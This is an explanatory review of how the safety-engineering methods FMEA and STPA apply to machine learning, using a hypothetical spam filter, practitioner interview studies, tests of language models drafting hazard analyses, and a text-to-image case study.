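# Applying STPA and FMEA to machine learning development

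## How FMEA and STPA look for hazards

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are methods for working out, before any accident, how a technology could cause harm. Engineers apply them to aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Since 2022, Shalaleh Rismani of McGill University, Renee Shelby of Google and several colleagues have tried them on machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. They focus on what they call social and ethical risk, which covers harm that such software may do to users, society or the environment.

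Most checks on machine learning have a narrower scope. Model-centric review assesses one trained model by its own properties, such as how often it is right, whether its errors fall evenly across groups of people, and whether its outputs contain anything dangerous. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for testing AI systems against ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% assess its output, and 25.4% assess how people interact with the output (one measure can count in several categories). The collection closed in early 2024, but *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly describes most safety tests for large language models, the models behind chatbots, as scoring isolated prompts and replies.

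A good result for the model may not carry over to the product that people use. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both the programming interface that evaluators normally use and the ChatGPT website, which adds its own instructions and moderation. With web search off, the website was less accurate on both benchmarks, by two or three percentage points. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. When the model refused a prompt in one setting, it often answered it in another. These gaps are modest and concern one company's model, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is not in itself a harm. On one of the benchmarks, though, the difference between the website and the programming interface was too large to attribute to chance,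 which suggests that the layers around the model contributed to it.

A model's safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that a well-performing model is not enough for safety and not always necessary for it, citing the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 as an example. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation contributed to the crashes. The US House of Representatives also blamed commercial pressure from Airbus, wrong assumptions about how pilots would perform, and concealment inside Boeing, none of which would have been found by testing the automation alone.

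A hypothetical spam filter illustrates the same problem. The filter scores how closely each incoming email resembles spam, and moves the email to a spam folder if the score exceeds a threshold. In tests, the scores separate spam from wanted mail very well for every group of senders that the reviewers thought to check, so the model passes. The company then picks a low threshold, so a hospital's appointment letter goes to the spam folder, which the patient rarely opens.

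### Where the methods come from

FMEA belongs to reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping parts working. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* credits the US military with developing it in the 1940s and dates the first formal document to 1949, though Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that the literature disagrees about both the year and the inventor. STPA is much younger. According to Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, software had made systems too complex for the older methods, and in the early 2000s Nancy Leveson of MIT proposed a different account of how accidents happen, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and arises from how the parts interact. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, the manual for the method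 they built on STAMP, give the example of air traffic. If every airline chose the best schedule for itself, they might all try to land at Chicago at 5 pm, so somebody has to control the distance between aircraft, which is not a property of any one of them.

### FMEA

An FMEA team first lists the functions of a product or the steps of a process, then fills in a row for each way a function or step could go wrong. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes this standard sequence and applies both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software.

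One function of the spam filter is to let wanted mail through. A failure mode is a particular way of failing at that function, such as sending a wanted message to the spam folder. The effect is that the recipient misses the message. The team scores the severity of the effect from 1 to 10, and might give a missed hospital appointment a 7. It then identifies the cause, in this case a threshold too low for the short automated letters that hospitals send, and scores how often this is likely to occur, say 4. Finally, the team names the control, which is whatever would reveal the failure. Some recipients look through their spam folders and complain to the help desk, but most do not, so the team gives detection a 6. In *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a standard rating table, a 6 means the control has a low chance of catching the failure.

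The Risk Priority Number, or RPN, is the product of the three scores:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection = 7 × 4 × 6 = 168

An RPN can range from 1 to 1,000. The team recommends an action for each failure mode, and deals with the failure modes with high RPNs first.

The result looks more exact than it is, since every score is a judgement. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scoring sheet for manufacturing processes, allows a team whose members propose 2 and 6 for the same item to settle on the average, 4. If they were scoring occurrence for the spam filter, their original scores would give RPNs of 84 and 252. Multiplying the scores also hides what kind of problem an RPN represents. A trivial annoyance with severity 3, occurrence 8 and detection 7 also has an RPN of 168.

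### Which way the detection score runs

The detection score must rise as a failure gets harder to detect, because a high RPN calls for action and a failure that nobody notices needs action more than an obvious one. In the standard table, 10 means that there is no control or that the control cannot catch the failure, and 1 means that the control will almost certainly catch it. The 2023 text-to-image paper scores detection in the same direction. The 2022 preprint of *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, an interview study with 30 practitioners by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, reverses the scale, with 1 for the least likely detection and 10 for the most likely. The mistake is easy to make because the name "likelihood of detection" suggests that a higher number means detection is more likely.

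Reversing the detection scale by mistake changes the order of the list. Suppose the spam filter's team also scores the failure mode in which spam reaches the inbox. This is a nuisance (severity 3), it happens often (occurrence 7), and recipients see it at once and press a button to report it (detection 2). On a reversed scale, each detection score *d* becomes 11 − *d*.

| Failure mode | Severity × occurrence | Detection, correct scale | RPN | Detection, reversed scale | RPN |
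|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted mail goes to the spam folder | 7 × 4 = 28 | 6 | 168 | 5 | 140 |
| Spam reaches the inbox | 3 × 7 = 21 | 2 | 42 | 9 | 189 |

The correct scale ranks the lost letters first by a factor of four, but with the reversed scale the team would work on the visible nuisance first. The reversal lowers scores most for failures that no control can reveal. Such a failure with severity 7 and occurrence 4 should score 280, but on the reversed scale it scores 28. The error probably had little effect on the interview study, because the study aimed to collect practitioners' first reactions to the methods. It would have a greater effect on a team that copied the preprint's scale into a spreadsheet.

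### STPA

An STPA team starts with the outcomes that people want to avoid and works back towards causes. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps.

In the first step, the team names losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders are unwilling to accept. Losses include death and injury, but also leaks of private information and ruined reputations, which makes the method easier to apply to social and ethical risks. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss in bad conditions. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, people may die if the plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby city. The engineers cannot control the wind, so the hazard is the release. For the spam filter, the loss is that somebody is harmed because they did not receive a message, and the hazard is that the mail service withholds a wanted message without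 the recipient's knowledge. "The threshold is too low" is a possible cause, not a hazard, and a team that wrote it down at this stage might overlook other causes. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint: the service must deliver wanted mail or alert the recipient in time.

The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, which may be wrong. In the spam filter's diagram, the engineers who set the threshold are at the top, the filter that delivers or withholds mail is below them, and the mailboxes are at the bottom. The engineers receive a count of how often recipients press the button to report spam, but complaints about missing messages go to the help desk, which retrieves the messages and closes the cases. The engineers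 therefore set the threshold without ever seeing which messages the filter wrongly blocked.

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can be enough to expose flaws of this sort, such as a controller without the feedback it needs, or feedback that goes to somebody who cannot act on it. The spam filter has both flaws. In the FMEA, the help desk counted as a control, which lowered the detection score to 6. An attentive FMEA team might have noticed that the help desk has no authority over the threshold, but the detection column records only how likely somebody is to catch the failure.

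With the diagram in hand, the team takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Such a case is an unsafe control action, or UCA. There are four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

| How the action is unsafe | Example: the engineers set the threshold |
|---|---|
| Not given | They leave the threshold alone while the filter withholds a new hospital's letters |
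| Given | They lower the threshold when ordinary hospital letters already score just beneath it |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | They raise the threshold only after the dates in the withheld letters have passed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | They keep an emergency low threshold in force after a wave of spam has ended |

Each entry has to include its context, because lowering a threshold is not dangerous in itself. If it were always dangerous, designers would leave the option out. The context must be the actual state of affairs, not what the controller believes. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but that claim does not cover the contexts, so the analyst still has to think of ones such as the hospital.

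The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would happen. The controller may break down, follow a flawed rule, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or act on a false process model. The team also looks for cases in which the controller gives the right command but the system fails to carry it out. In one possible scenario for the spam filter, the count of reported spam falls each time the engineers lower the threshold. They don't hear about lost mail because the help desk doesn't pass those reports on to them, so they conclude that the filter withholds hardly anything but spam and lower the threshold again. This happens even though the filter applies the threshold it was given, the help desk helps everyone who calls, and the engineers follow their figures. The remedy is to give the engineers new feedback, such as a weekly sample of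 withheld mail to read.

The handbook describes a similar real case. Pilots using a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking its pedals, although identical pedals held up in the aircraft. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as a plane comes to a stop, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Stronger pedals would have hidden the problem. Finding scenarios like these takes some imagination, and newcomers can get stuck. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, with a way to check for gaps.

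### Failures and likelihoods

FMEA examines a system part by part, which works well when the parts behave together as they do alone. Leveson and Thomas argue that software has made such systems rarer. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs gave off false touchdown signals as they unfolded. This was normal for the legs, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software took the signals for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, so there was no failure for an FMEA to list. Slides from 2018 by INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, accordingly assign "unreliable but not unsafe" scenarios to FMEA and "unsafe but not unreliable" ones to STPA. This division slightly understates what FMEA can do, since it did find the lost hospital letter. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything the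 older methods found, and more, in all the comparisons they mention. However, they developed STPA, and the support they cite is a set of presentations at MIT's own workshops on it.

STPA also does not use likelihoods. It is a worst-case method, so the analyst lists any action that could lead to a hazard, even when a safeguard exists. Leveson and Thomas distrust likelihood estimates because people are bad at judging the chance of rare events, and because software and people do not fail at random as worn metal does. They cite an aircraft battery maker that expected one venting cell in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

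A drawback of STPA is that it produces a long list with no RPN to sort it. A team can rank the entries by the losses they lead to, and a 2023 guide from VTT, the Finnish research centre, treats prioritisation as an optional extension. Many safety engineers would still want likelihoods. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the severity and probability of each harm as central to safety engineering. Machine learning gives these engineers some support, because a trained model, unlike most software, has an error rate that a team can measure. The spam filter's engineers could count how much of the wanted mail in a test set it withholds and base the occurrence score on that. Their figure would hold only for mail like the mail in the test, however. The National Academies warn against trusting a learned model on inputs that its training data did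 not cover, which could well include letters from a newly opened hospital.

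## What thirty practitioners said about the two methods

FMEA and STPA come from safety engineering. To find out how people outside that field would view them, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who assess, manage or research the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They presented the results in 2023 at CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction.

The participants worked at six companies, mainly large multinationals, and most lived in North America. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers such as ethics reviewers, eight were managers, and only two were engineers. Rismani and colleagues found them through professional contacts, conference publications and recommendations from earlier participants. The interviews took place between June and August 2022 and lasted about an hour. Participants first described how they handled risk at work. The interviewer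 then explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. After each explanation, they spent ten minutes discussing how the participant might apply the method to a system the participant had already assessed. The order of the methods alternated between interviews.

### How participants managed risk

Participants did not share a definition of what they were managing. Some defined it as harm to users and society, others as a breach of their company's published AI principles, and a smaller number as a violation of human rights. A product manager noticed that sociologists talked about harms while engineers talked about failures. Many participants saw some value in the vagueness because a strict definition might leave out the harms of a new technology.

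The practitioners largely improvised their methods. Reviewers usually began by listing possible harms, drawing on published research, brainstorming and, if they had the resources, conversations with the communities concerned. Engineers tested accuracy and then added tests for ethical risk that one of them called "bespoke for every project". Managers read product teams' documents and questioned their procedures. After a product launched, participants had no rigorous way to find harm and relied on reports from users, the media or outside auditors.

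Participants at four of the six companies described a formal ethics review, but where the review was opt-in, only some teams went through it. The reviewers often worked outside the product teams, which had incentives to launch, and lacked the power to act on their findings. It was sometimes unclear who was responsible for a check. For example, one product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should assess a dataset that several products used for adversarial testing.

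Like the help desk in the spam filter example, these reviewers receive feedback that they cannot act on. No test of a model would reveal this, but ordinary interviews did, without an STPA.

### Reactions to FMEA

Participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring order to their work. Several suggested ways to do FMEA's first step, listing functions or process steps. A team could list what a product is for (a food-tracking app logs meals and informs the user) or the stages of development, from collecting data to deployment. But they did not see how to list the functions inside a model. A research scientist explained that a large model's functions are spread through its internal representations, without boundaries between them.

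Participants found it easy to think of failure modes. One suggested a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes. But they doubted they could ever list them all, because many ethical failures only become visible once a system is in use. They also wanted the "effect" column to specify who is affected, and asked how far they should protect the company's interests as opposed to those of users or society. The answer could change the whole ranking, since a failure that barely harms the company may be severe for the person it affects.

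Finding causes and controls seemed worthwhile to the practitioners, although both are still open research problems for social harms. Scoring would be harder, because FMEA's occurrence score requires an estimate of how likely a harm is, and a research scientist had described earlier in the interviews not knowing whether a harm was 10% or 90% likely.

Participants' main complaint was that FMEA does not cover social context. It has no step for examining how people and the system affect each other, so participants thought a team would have to get that knowledge elsewhere. A few also said that FMEA resembled exercises they already ran. For them, it might do more to organize the existing list of harms than to add to it.

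### Reactions to STPA

Participants preferred STPA's approach of starting with stakeholders and losses, though the social scientists and ethicists among them wanted guidance on whose values should count.

Participants disagreed about the control structure. They thought it could show either the company's internal processes or the interactions between people and the product. One participant thought that a diagram would stop the list of risks from growing forever. Others could not tell where the diagram should end, for instance if the harm was ecological. An ethicist objected that the analyst has to replace social phenomena with proxies, which will always be inadequate. For example, it is hard to say what control action passes between an image generator and a group of people its pictures stereotype. A research scientist had found it very hard to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire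 machine learning system, which this step requires.

The four types of unsafe control action were popular with participants, some of whom wanted to apply them to design choices early in development. The interviews left little time to discuss loss scenarios, so the study has almost no findings on that step.

Participants also doubted that either method would work for a model without a fixed use, such as a large language model. They expected resistance from their employers, and one product manager said that companies would have to hire a new type of person and dramatically change their incentives. STPA seemed harder to introduce than FMEA because it needs more coordination between teams and fewer people were familiar with anything like it. Participants wanted concrete evidence of STPA's benefits before they would explore it.

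### First impressions and experience

The interviews could not provide that evidence because they recorded the first impressions of people who had no safety-engineering training and had just heard a five-minute explanation. Nobody carried out an analysis, so there is no way to tell whether either method would find more hazards than the participants' own brainstorming. The study is better evidence on whether reviewers would accept the methods and what obstacles they would face.

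Rismani and colleagues conclude that such methods are "necessary but not enough". They argue well that the methods are not enough. If a company builds software to classify people by gender, for example, FMEA or STPA might make it marginally safer but could not settle whether anyone should automate that task. But 30 favourable reactions don't show that the methods are necessary.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) were more sceptical in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, a smaller study from Carnegie Mellon University. They interviewed eight people in industry, consulting and teaching for half an hour each. They had approached 37, and suspect that the subject put some off because admitting knowledge of a risk can create liability. All eight interviewees thought it important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal, tracked process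 at their company.

Several practitioners had seen problems with hazard analysis. One had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which valued the thinking but found the method too complicated for the team's schedule. A consultant had a client who struggled to train staff in STPA. Another consultant complained that some organisations analysed hazards mainly to placate newer employees. One participant ran a formal process in spreadsheets because the company would not pay for specialised software. Another said a designer colleague was usually left out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Martelaro and colleagues conclude that formal methods are rare mainly because existing ones do not meet practitioners' needs, and they call for new tools.

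Both studies found the same obstacles, chiefly incentives and the speed of development. Their findings about the methods differ, probably because Rismani and colleagues asked people to imagine using them, while Martelaro and colleagues asked what had happened at work. Martelaro and colleagues spoke to only eight people, recruited through personal connections and referrals, so their evidence is weak, but a report of a failed attempt is still better evidence about adoption than an optimistic prediction.

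### Handing the work to language models

Simple arithmetic supports the worry about time. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The problem extends beyond technology companies. *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, a paper on AI support for STPA, describes the method as time-consuming and training in it as resource-intensive.

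One reply is to let a large language model write the first draft of the analysis. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that this would make STPA practical for everyday software. For a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Identifying hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

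Some of the problems they found lie well outside the model. For instance, users had no way to withdraw consent to the use of their data. Hong and colleagues also proposed a dashboard for monitoring the system, and when they checked it for unsafe control actions, they realised that the operator might stop looking at it after too many notifications. Reviewing only the model would have given them no reason to consider the operator. They responded to the risk with procedures for reducing false alarms and a monthly check-in with the operator.

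But a longer list also makes it easier to lose sight of what matters. The paper prints four of the 50 hazards, and the one most likely to get somebody hurt is that the chatbot recommends trails in hazardous conditions. Hong and colleagues designed controls for the other three: poor personalisation, the lack of a dashboard and the missing consent mechanism. By the handbook's definition, a missing dashboard is more a possible cause of a hazard than a hazard. They admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and warn that developers without safety training may do it superficially. They had no expert analysis of the chatbot to compare theirs with. They also cite both interview studies on the need for incentives and management support, which a first draft produced with little effort does not provide.

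### What the tests measured

Early tests gave mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about unsafe control actions in three versions of a water heater. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers, but only 35% of the words were correct and useful. That share fell from about half for the simplest heater to under 30% for the most complex.

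In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's output with published expert analyses of an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. When they just asked for an STPA, ChatGPT missed some of the experts' unsafe control actions. When they took it through the method step by step, it produced all of the experts' items and some new ones. The best results came when experts also reviewed each answer before asking the next question, but this took the most time and skill of the three approaches. The study did not test whether it was faster than experts working without ChatGPT.

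Results without expert help have stayed poor in at least one related method, HAZOP, which engineers use on industrial processes. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) finds that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models generated were semantically valid.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues report much higher figures for STPA. They gave GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*, and annotators rated 78% of the 50 unsafe control actions and 98% of the 50 loss scenarios it generated correct and useful. The ratings look generous, because 22 of the loss scenarios concerned hazards that the researchers had included from other examples in the handbook. For instance, the annotators accepted as useful to the aircraft brake analysis a scenario in which a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific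 data. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have been trained on the handbook.

These ratings measure how many of a model's suggestions are good, but a safety team also needs to know what the model missed. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, measured omissions directly, using 100 patents for technical systems. A single query found 65.6% of the sensors, controllers and other control components in a patent, and combining the answers to four differently worded queries raised this to 92.1%. This improves the inventory for STPA's control structure, but it depends on the document naming everything that matters, and a patent for a spam filter would probably not mention the help desk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an analysis of AI deployment that used a language model to draft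 loss scenarios, a later step in STPA, cautions that such help can skew which scenarios the analysts consider.

FMEA would need language models to score risks as well as describe them, and they are worse at scoring. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on hazard cases from the car industry, all involving unintended drive force. Engineers in that industry rate how severe a hazard is, how often the situation arises and whether people could avoid the harm, then use a table to convert the ratings into a required safety level. The models often described the hazards plausibly, but their best macro-F1 score on the safety level was 0.261. Macro-F1 gives rare levels the same weight as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. When the models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the share of cases that needed a special safety level but did not get one rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

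### Running STPA on the tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can cause harm if engineers rely on a bad draft. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore ran STPA on a tool they had built to perform STPA. Their control structure includes the language model, the software that checks its output, the gate that releases finished reports and the engineer on call. Three of the hazards they list concern the setup around the model: an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a system description tampered with to steer the analysis. They derived 29 rules from the analysis, 21 for what the tool writes and 8 for the setup around the model.

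To keep the model from skipping cases, the tool takes each control action in the control structure diagram and creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The results still depended heavily on the model. Across three systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Much of this gap probably comes from the diagram, which the model still draws freely. If the model leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller's actions.

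On 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as invented citations, the 21 writing rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. The evidence on the 8 hazards is weaker. Two strong models recovered all 8 when they analysed the tool, and a weaker pair recovered 3, but the models' instructions already contained the rules. Without the rules, the weaker pair recovered 6. Tetteh and colleagues take this as a sign that the hazards are inherent in such tools, but it also suggests that the count is a poor measure of what the rules add. Practising safety engineers have not yet scored the tool's analyses, so the 183 unsafe control actions could omit some that an expert would consider obvious.

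## What the two methods found in text-to-image development

The practitioners in the interviews wanted evidence before they would try STPA. Rismani and colleagues provided some in 2023 by applying STPA and FMEA to a text-to-image system, which generates images from written prompts. They used the original versions of both methods to see whether these would identify social and ethical risks.

To learn how text-to-image systems work, the researchers first held 90-minute workshops with fifteen professional artists from six countries, who had all used text-to-image models. The artists described how they worked with the models, what had gone wrong and what they valued. The researchers also held hour-long interviews with eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed the release of such models. The lead author then carried out one FMEA and one STPA on each of three stages, spending 10 to 12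 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

They analysed a plausible composite of public demos that companies released in 2022 and 2023. One filter checks the user's prompt, the model generates 16 images, and another filter checks the images.

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with prompt and image filters | 14 | 16 |
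| A filmmaker's use of the demo | 11 | 9 |

The entries add up to 94, but the lists overlap. For example, both lists for the first stage include filters that remove too much or too little. Rismani and colleagues report only "50+" hazards and failures and call the lists illustrative, so the counts don't show which method finds more. Outside readers can check only part of the work, because the paper's tables give nine of the failure modes and 19 of the unsafe control actions. An appendix table meant for the data-filtering stage also repeats eight entries from the next stage, apparently by mistake.

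### Filtering the training data

Text-to-image models learn from pictures and captions, mostly collected from the web. Companies publish little about how they filter this material, so Rismani and colleagues took their list of steps from the documentation of a dataset for Parti, a Google model. There are six filters, which remove:

- records containing sensitive data
- text that is not in English
- adult images
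- text associated with adult content
- pairs in which the text does not match the picture
- text that consists mostly of numbers

For the FMEA, the lead author considered whether each filter could fail to work at all, catch too little, remove too much, or do something unintended. Of the 22 failure modes, ten concern the quality of the images or how well they match the prompt, and the other 12 have clear social or ethical implications. For example, if the filter for sensitive data misses something, the model may reproduce it.

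The most unusual failure mode concerns the language filter, which might remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. A model trained on the remaining text would not learn those words. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the demo could fail to interpret prompts from artists in these groups.

The main text of the paper leaves out the RPNs, but the appendix gives six of them:

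| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody filters the training data for sensitive content | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| The sensitive-data filter misses some of it | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| The sensitive-data filter also removes harmless data | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |
| The prompt filter is out of date and lets inappropriate words through | 6 | 7 | 7 | 294 |
| The prompt filter misses foreign phrases written in Latin letters | 6 | 7 | 7 | 294 |
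| The prompt filter rejects harmless prompts | 7 | 5 | 7 | 245 |

No RPN has been published for the language filter or for anything in the filmmaker's stage. Some of the published scores are debatable. For example, rejecting a harmless prompt has a higher severity score than accepting an inappropriate one, which makes sense for the artist but perhaps not for the people in the resulting picture. Severity may therefore depend on who is affected, which participants in the earlier interviews had wanted the "effect" column to specify.

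The STPA of the same stage started from what the artists and developers valued. Rismani and colleagues turned these values into six losses: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The list reflects whom they consulted. For example, reputation means the artist's or the company's, so the list has no separate loss for a stranger whose private photograph resurfaces in a generated image.

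They then named three hazards: the training dataset may contain low-quality text-image pairs, contain harmful content, or lack diversity.

The control structure has a "responsible ML" team at the top, which decides the ethical and legal requirements for a good dataset. Below it are the product team, which develops the model, and then the automated filters. The analysis covers four control actions: setting requirements for the filtering, setting requirements for the dataset's properties, designing new filters and choosing their thresholds.

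In one unsafe control action, the responsible ML team tells the product team too late what to filter. The product team then has no time to build the necessary filters and trains the model on a dataset with harmful content, which is one of the three hazards. Rismani and colleagues connect this hazard to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. They indicate that the late requirements can also lead to the other two hazards.

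This casts doubt on the lowest RPN in the table. The FMEA gives the complete absence of a sensitive-data filter a detection score of 2 because the model's developers are supposed to check, before training, that somebody has filtered the data. But the listed cause of that failure is that nobody required the filtering, in which case the developers may well not check for it. With a detection score of 9, the RPN would be 360, the highest of the six. The paper does not make this correction, although its two analyses contain the information needed to make it.

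Only the STPA includes the late requirements, partly because the analysts set up the FMEA to examine six filters and included no step in which one team instructs another. An FMEA team could have found the same problem by adding "agree on the filtering requirements" to its list of steps. STPA makes this omission less likely because an analyst who draws the control structure has to include whoever instructs the product team.

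### The finished demo and its user

In the next stage, the FMEA treats the prompt filter, the model and the image filter as three parts with one function each. Some of the failure modes it lists are purely technical, such as slow image generation. Others depend on who is using the demo. A filter based on one group's social norms may work badly for another, and the model may draw good pictures only of things familiar in Western culture.

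The STPA also includes the teams behind these parts. In its control structure, the responsible ML team designs and adjusts both filters, while the product team tunes the model and sets limits on what it can draw. The product team gets no feedback from the image filter. If the filter kept blocking harmless pictures of a religious ceremony, the product team would not see this and might leave the model's settings unchanged. Rismani and colleagues list the missing feedback as a possible cause of wrongly set limits. The engineers in the spam filter example had the same problem.

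However, the analysts assumed this control structure, which they call a potential configuration. They do not report that any company's product team actually lacks the filter's results. The gap therefore only illustrates what the method could reveal to a company that mapped its own teams accurately.

The last stage follows a filmmaker who uses the demo to make storyboards for a client. The failure modes include being unable to enter prompts in one's native language and choosing an image that harms a particular audience. The unsafe control actions include the filmmaker giving up after a few bad results and the finished video encouraging viewers to do something unsafe. Some of the entries are thin, such as the filmmaker's prompts producing images that are not very interesting. Another, the client stating the requirements late, could occur in any commissioned work. Rismani and colleagues say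 the literature had not discussed the client's role, which may be true, but that role has little to do with machine learning.

### Whether the findings were new

Rismani and colleagues judged novelty by comparing their lists with published research and media reports. Many entries were already known, such as filters that miss some adult content. The researchers describe the effect of English-word filters on changes in vocabulary as new, to the best of their knowledge.

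The underlying problem had been documented since at least 2016, when Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, ran language-identification tools on tweets in African American English and found that most of the tweets labelled "non-English" were English. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, repeated the test with 20,000 tweets. One popular tool classified "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. Among tweets of up to five words, Twitter's own tool recognised 73.7% of those with wording typical of white Americans as English, compared with 54.0% of those with wording typical of African Americans. The gaps were mostly small in longer tweets, but captions can also be short.

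*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is a better-known study of training data but a less exact precedent. It examined C4, a large collection of English web pages for training language models. C4's creators had discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. This removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned. These documents had already passed C4's language filter, so the figures measure only the blocklist's effect. The blocklist is closer to the filter for text associated with adult content than to the one for non-English text.

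Two fairly narrow contributions were therefore still new in 2023, the application to image generators and the point that a filter could exclude words because they are recent. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this in a more careful passage, claiming only that such failures were not widely discussed for text-to-image applications.

Later measurements make their prediction seem plausible, although they do not link a language filter's handling of any particular word to a failed image. In *AboutMe* (2024), one language filter was 2.4 times more likely to remove web pages associated with Eastern Asia than those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed languages, but the filters also mislabelled English text containing the names of foreign people, places and products.

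*DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 image and video models with pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "eggplant" and its Indian English equivalent, "brinjal". With short prompts, the dialect word lowered human ratings of the image models' results by 20% to 39%. British English words did the least damage. Captions in a large public collection of images used the British word instead of its standard American equivalent 37% of the time, compared with 3% for Indian English words and 1% for Chicano English words. This fits the prediction, but the words could also be rare because few people write them in captions, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare the collection with unfiltered data.

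*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a widely used version of the filter that removes mismatched pairs and found that it was more likely to exclude data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries. Rismani and colleagues give the opposite failure as their example for this filter, in which it lets mismatched pairs through. Their hazard of a dataset that lacks diversity would cover the exclusions, but it is so broad that it would also cover nearly any filter that removes the wrong data.

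The late requirements and the missing feedback are harder to check against the literature. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the literature omits such problems because companies keep their internal processes confidential. If so, the omission is weak evidence that nobody knew about them. The group had already heard in interviews about ethics reviewers who worked outside the product teams and could not act on their findings. So even before they drew the diagram, the analysts had good reason to look for trouble between the teams.

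### The missing comparison with model-centric review

Rismani and colleagues did not run a model-centric review alongside their FMEA and STPA analyses, so their results don't show that the two methods find problems such a review would miss. Showing this would require applying all three to the same product and comparing the results. Even a problem that is new to the literature can be easy to find by testing the model.

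The outcome is obvious in one respect, because testing a model's outputs could not reveal that one team sent its requirements to another too late. Testing could reveal the resulting harmful images, though, and the company could then look for the cause. The case study is therefore much better evidence that the two methods find causes that output testing misses than that they find harms it misses.

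The language filter is a good example, because two later studies tested models for related harms. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained models that match images with text, some only on pictures with English captions and others on pictures with captions in any language, translated into English. The English-only models did better on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition (70.4% correct against 68.2%), so a reviewer who relied on ImageNet would have concluded that the filter helped. On photographs of household items from 63 countries, however, the English-only models were 32.5 percentage points less accurate for the poorest households than for the richest, compared with a gap of 27.4 points for the other models.

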